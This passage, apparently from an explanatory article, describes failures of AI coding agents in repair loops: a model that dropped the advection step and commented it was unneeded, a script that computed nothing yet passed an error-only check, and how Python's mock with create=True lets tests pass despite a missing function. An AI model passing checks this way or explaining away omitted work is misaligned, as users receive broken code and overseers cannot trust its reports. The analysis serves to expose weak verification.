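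Some failures may have come from the repair loop. After several rounds of fixing errors, a model sometimes produced a solver for a different equation. In one case it left out the step that carries a substance along with the flow and added a comment saying the step wasn't needed. Another script defined a class and ended without calculating anything, but it passed because the software checked only for errors.

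The three models are now old, and newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes. But the check is also weak, because a system that accepts any program that runs without an error will also accept one that does nothing.

Nogueira and colleagues found that error messages usually help fix calls to missing functions. But an agent gets no error message if its tests don't run the call.

An agent's tests can even supply the missing function. Programmers often replace part of a program with a stand-in, called a mock, to test the rest separately. Python's standard mocking tool normally raises an error if the function being replaced doesn't exist, but the option `create=True` turns this check off. A test of the bucket sort could then pass with a mock `quicksort`, even though the program would fail for its users. A linter would still report the missing function, because the mock exists only in the test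 file.
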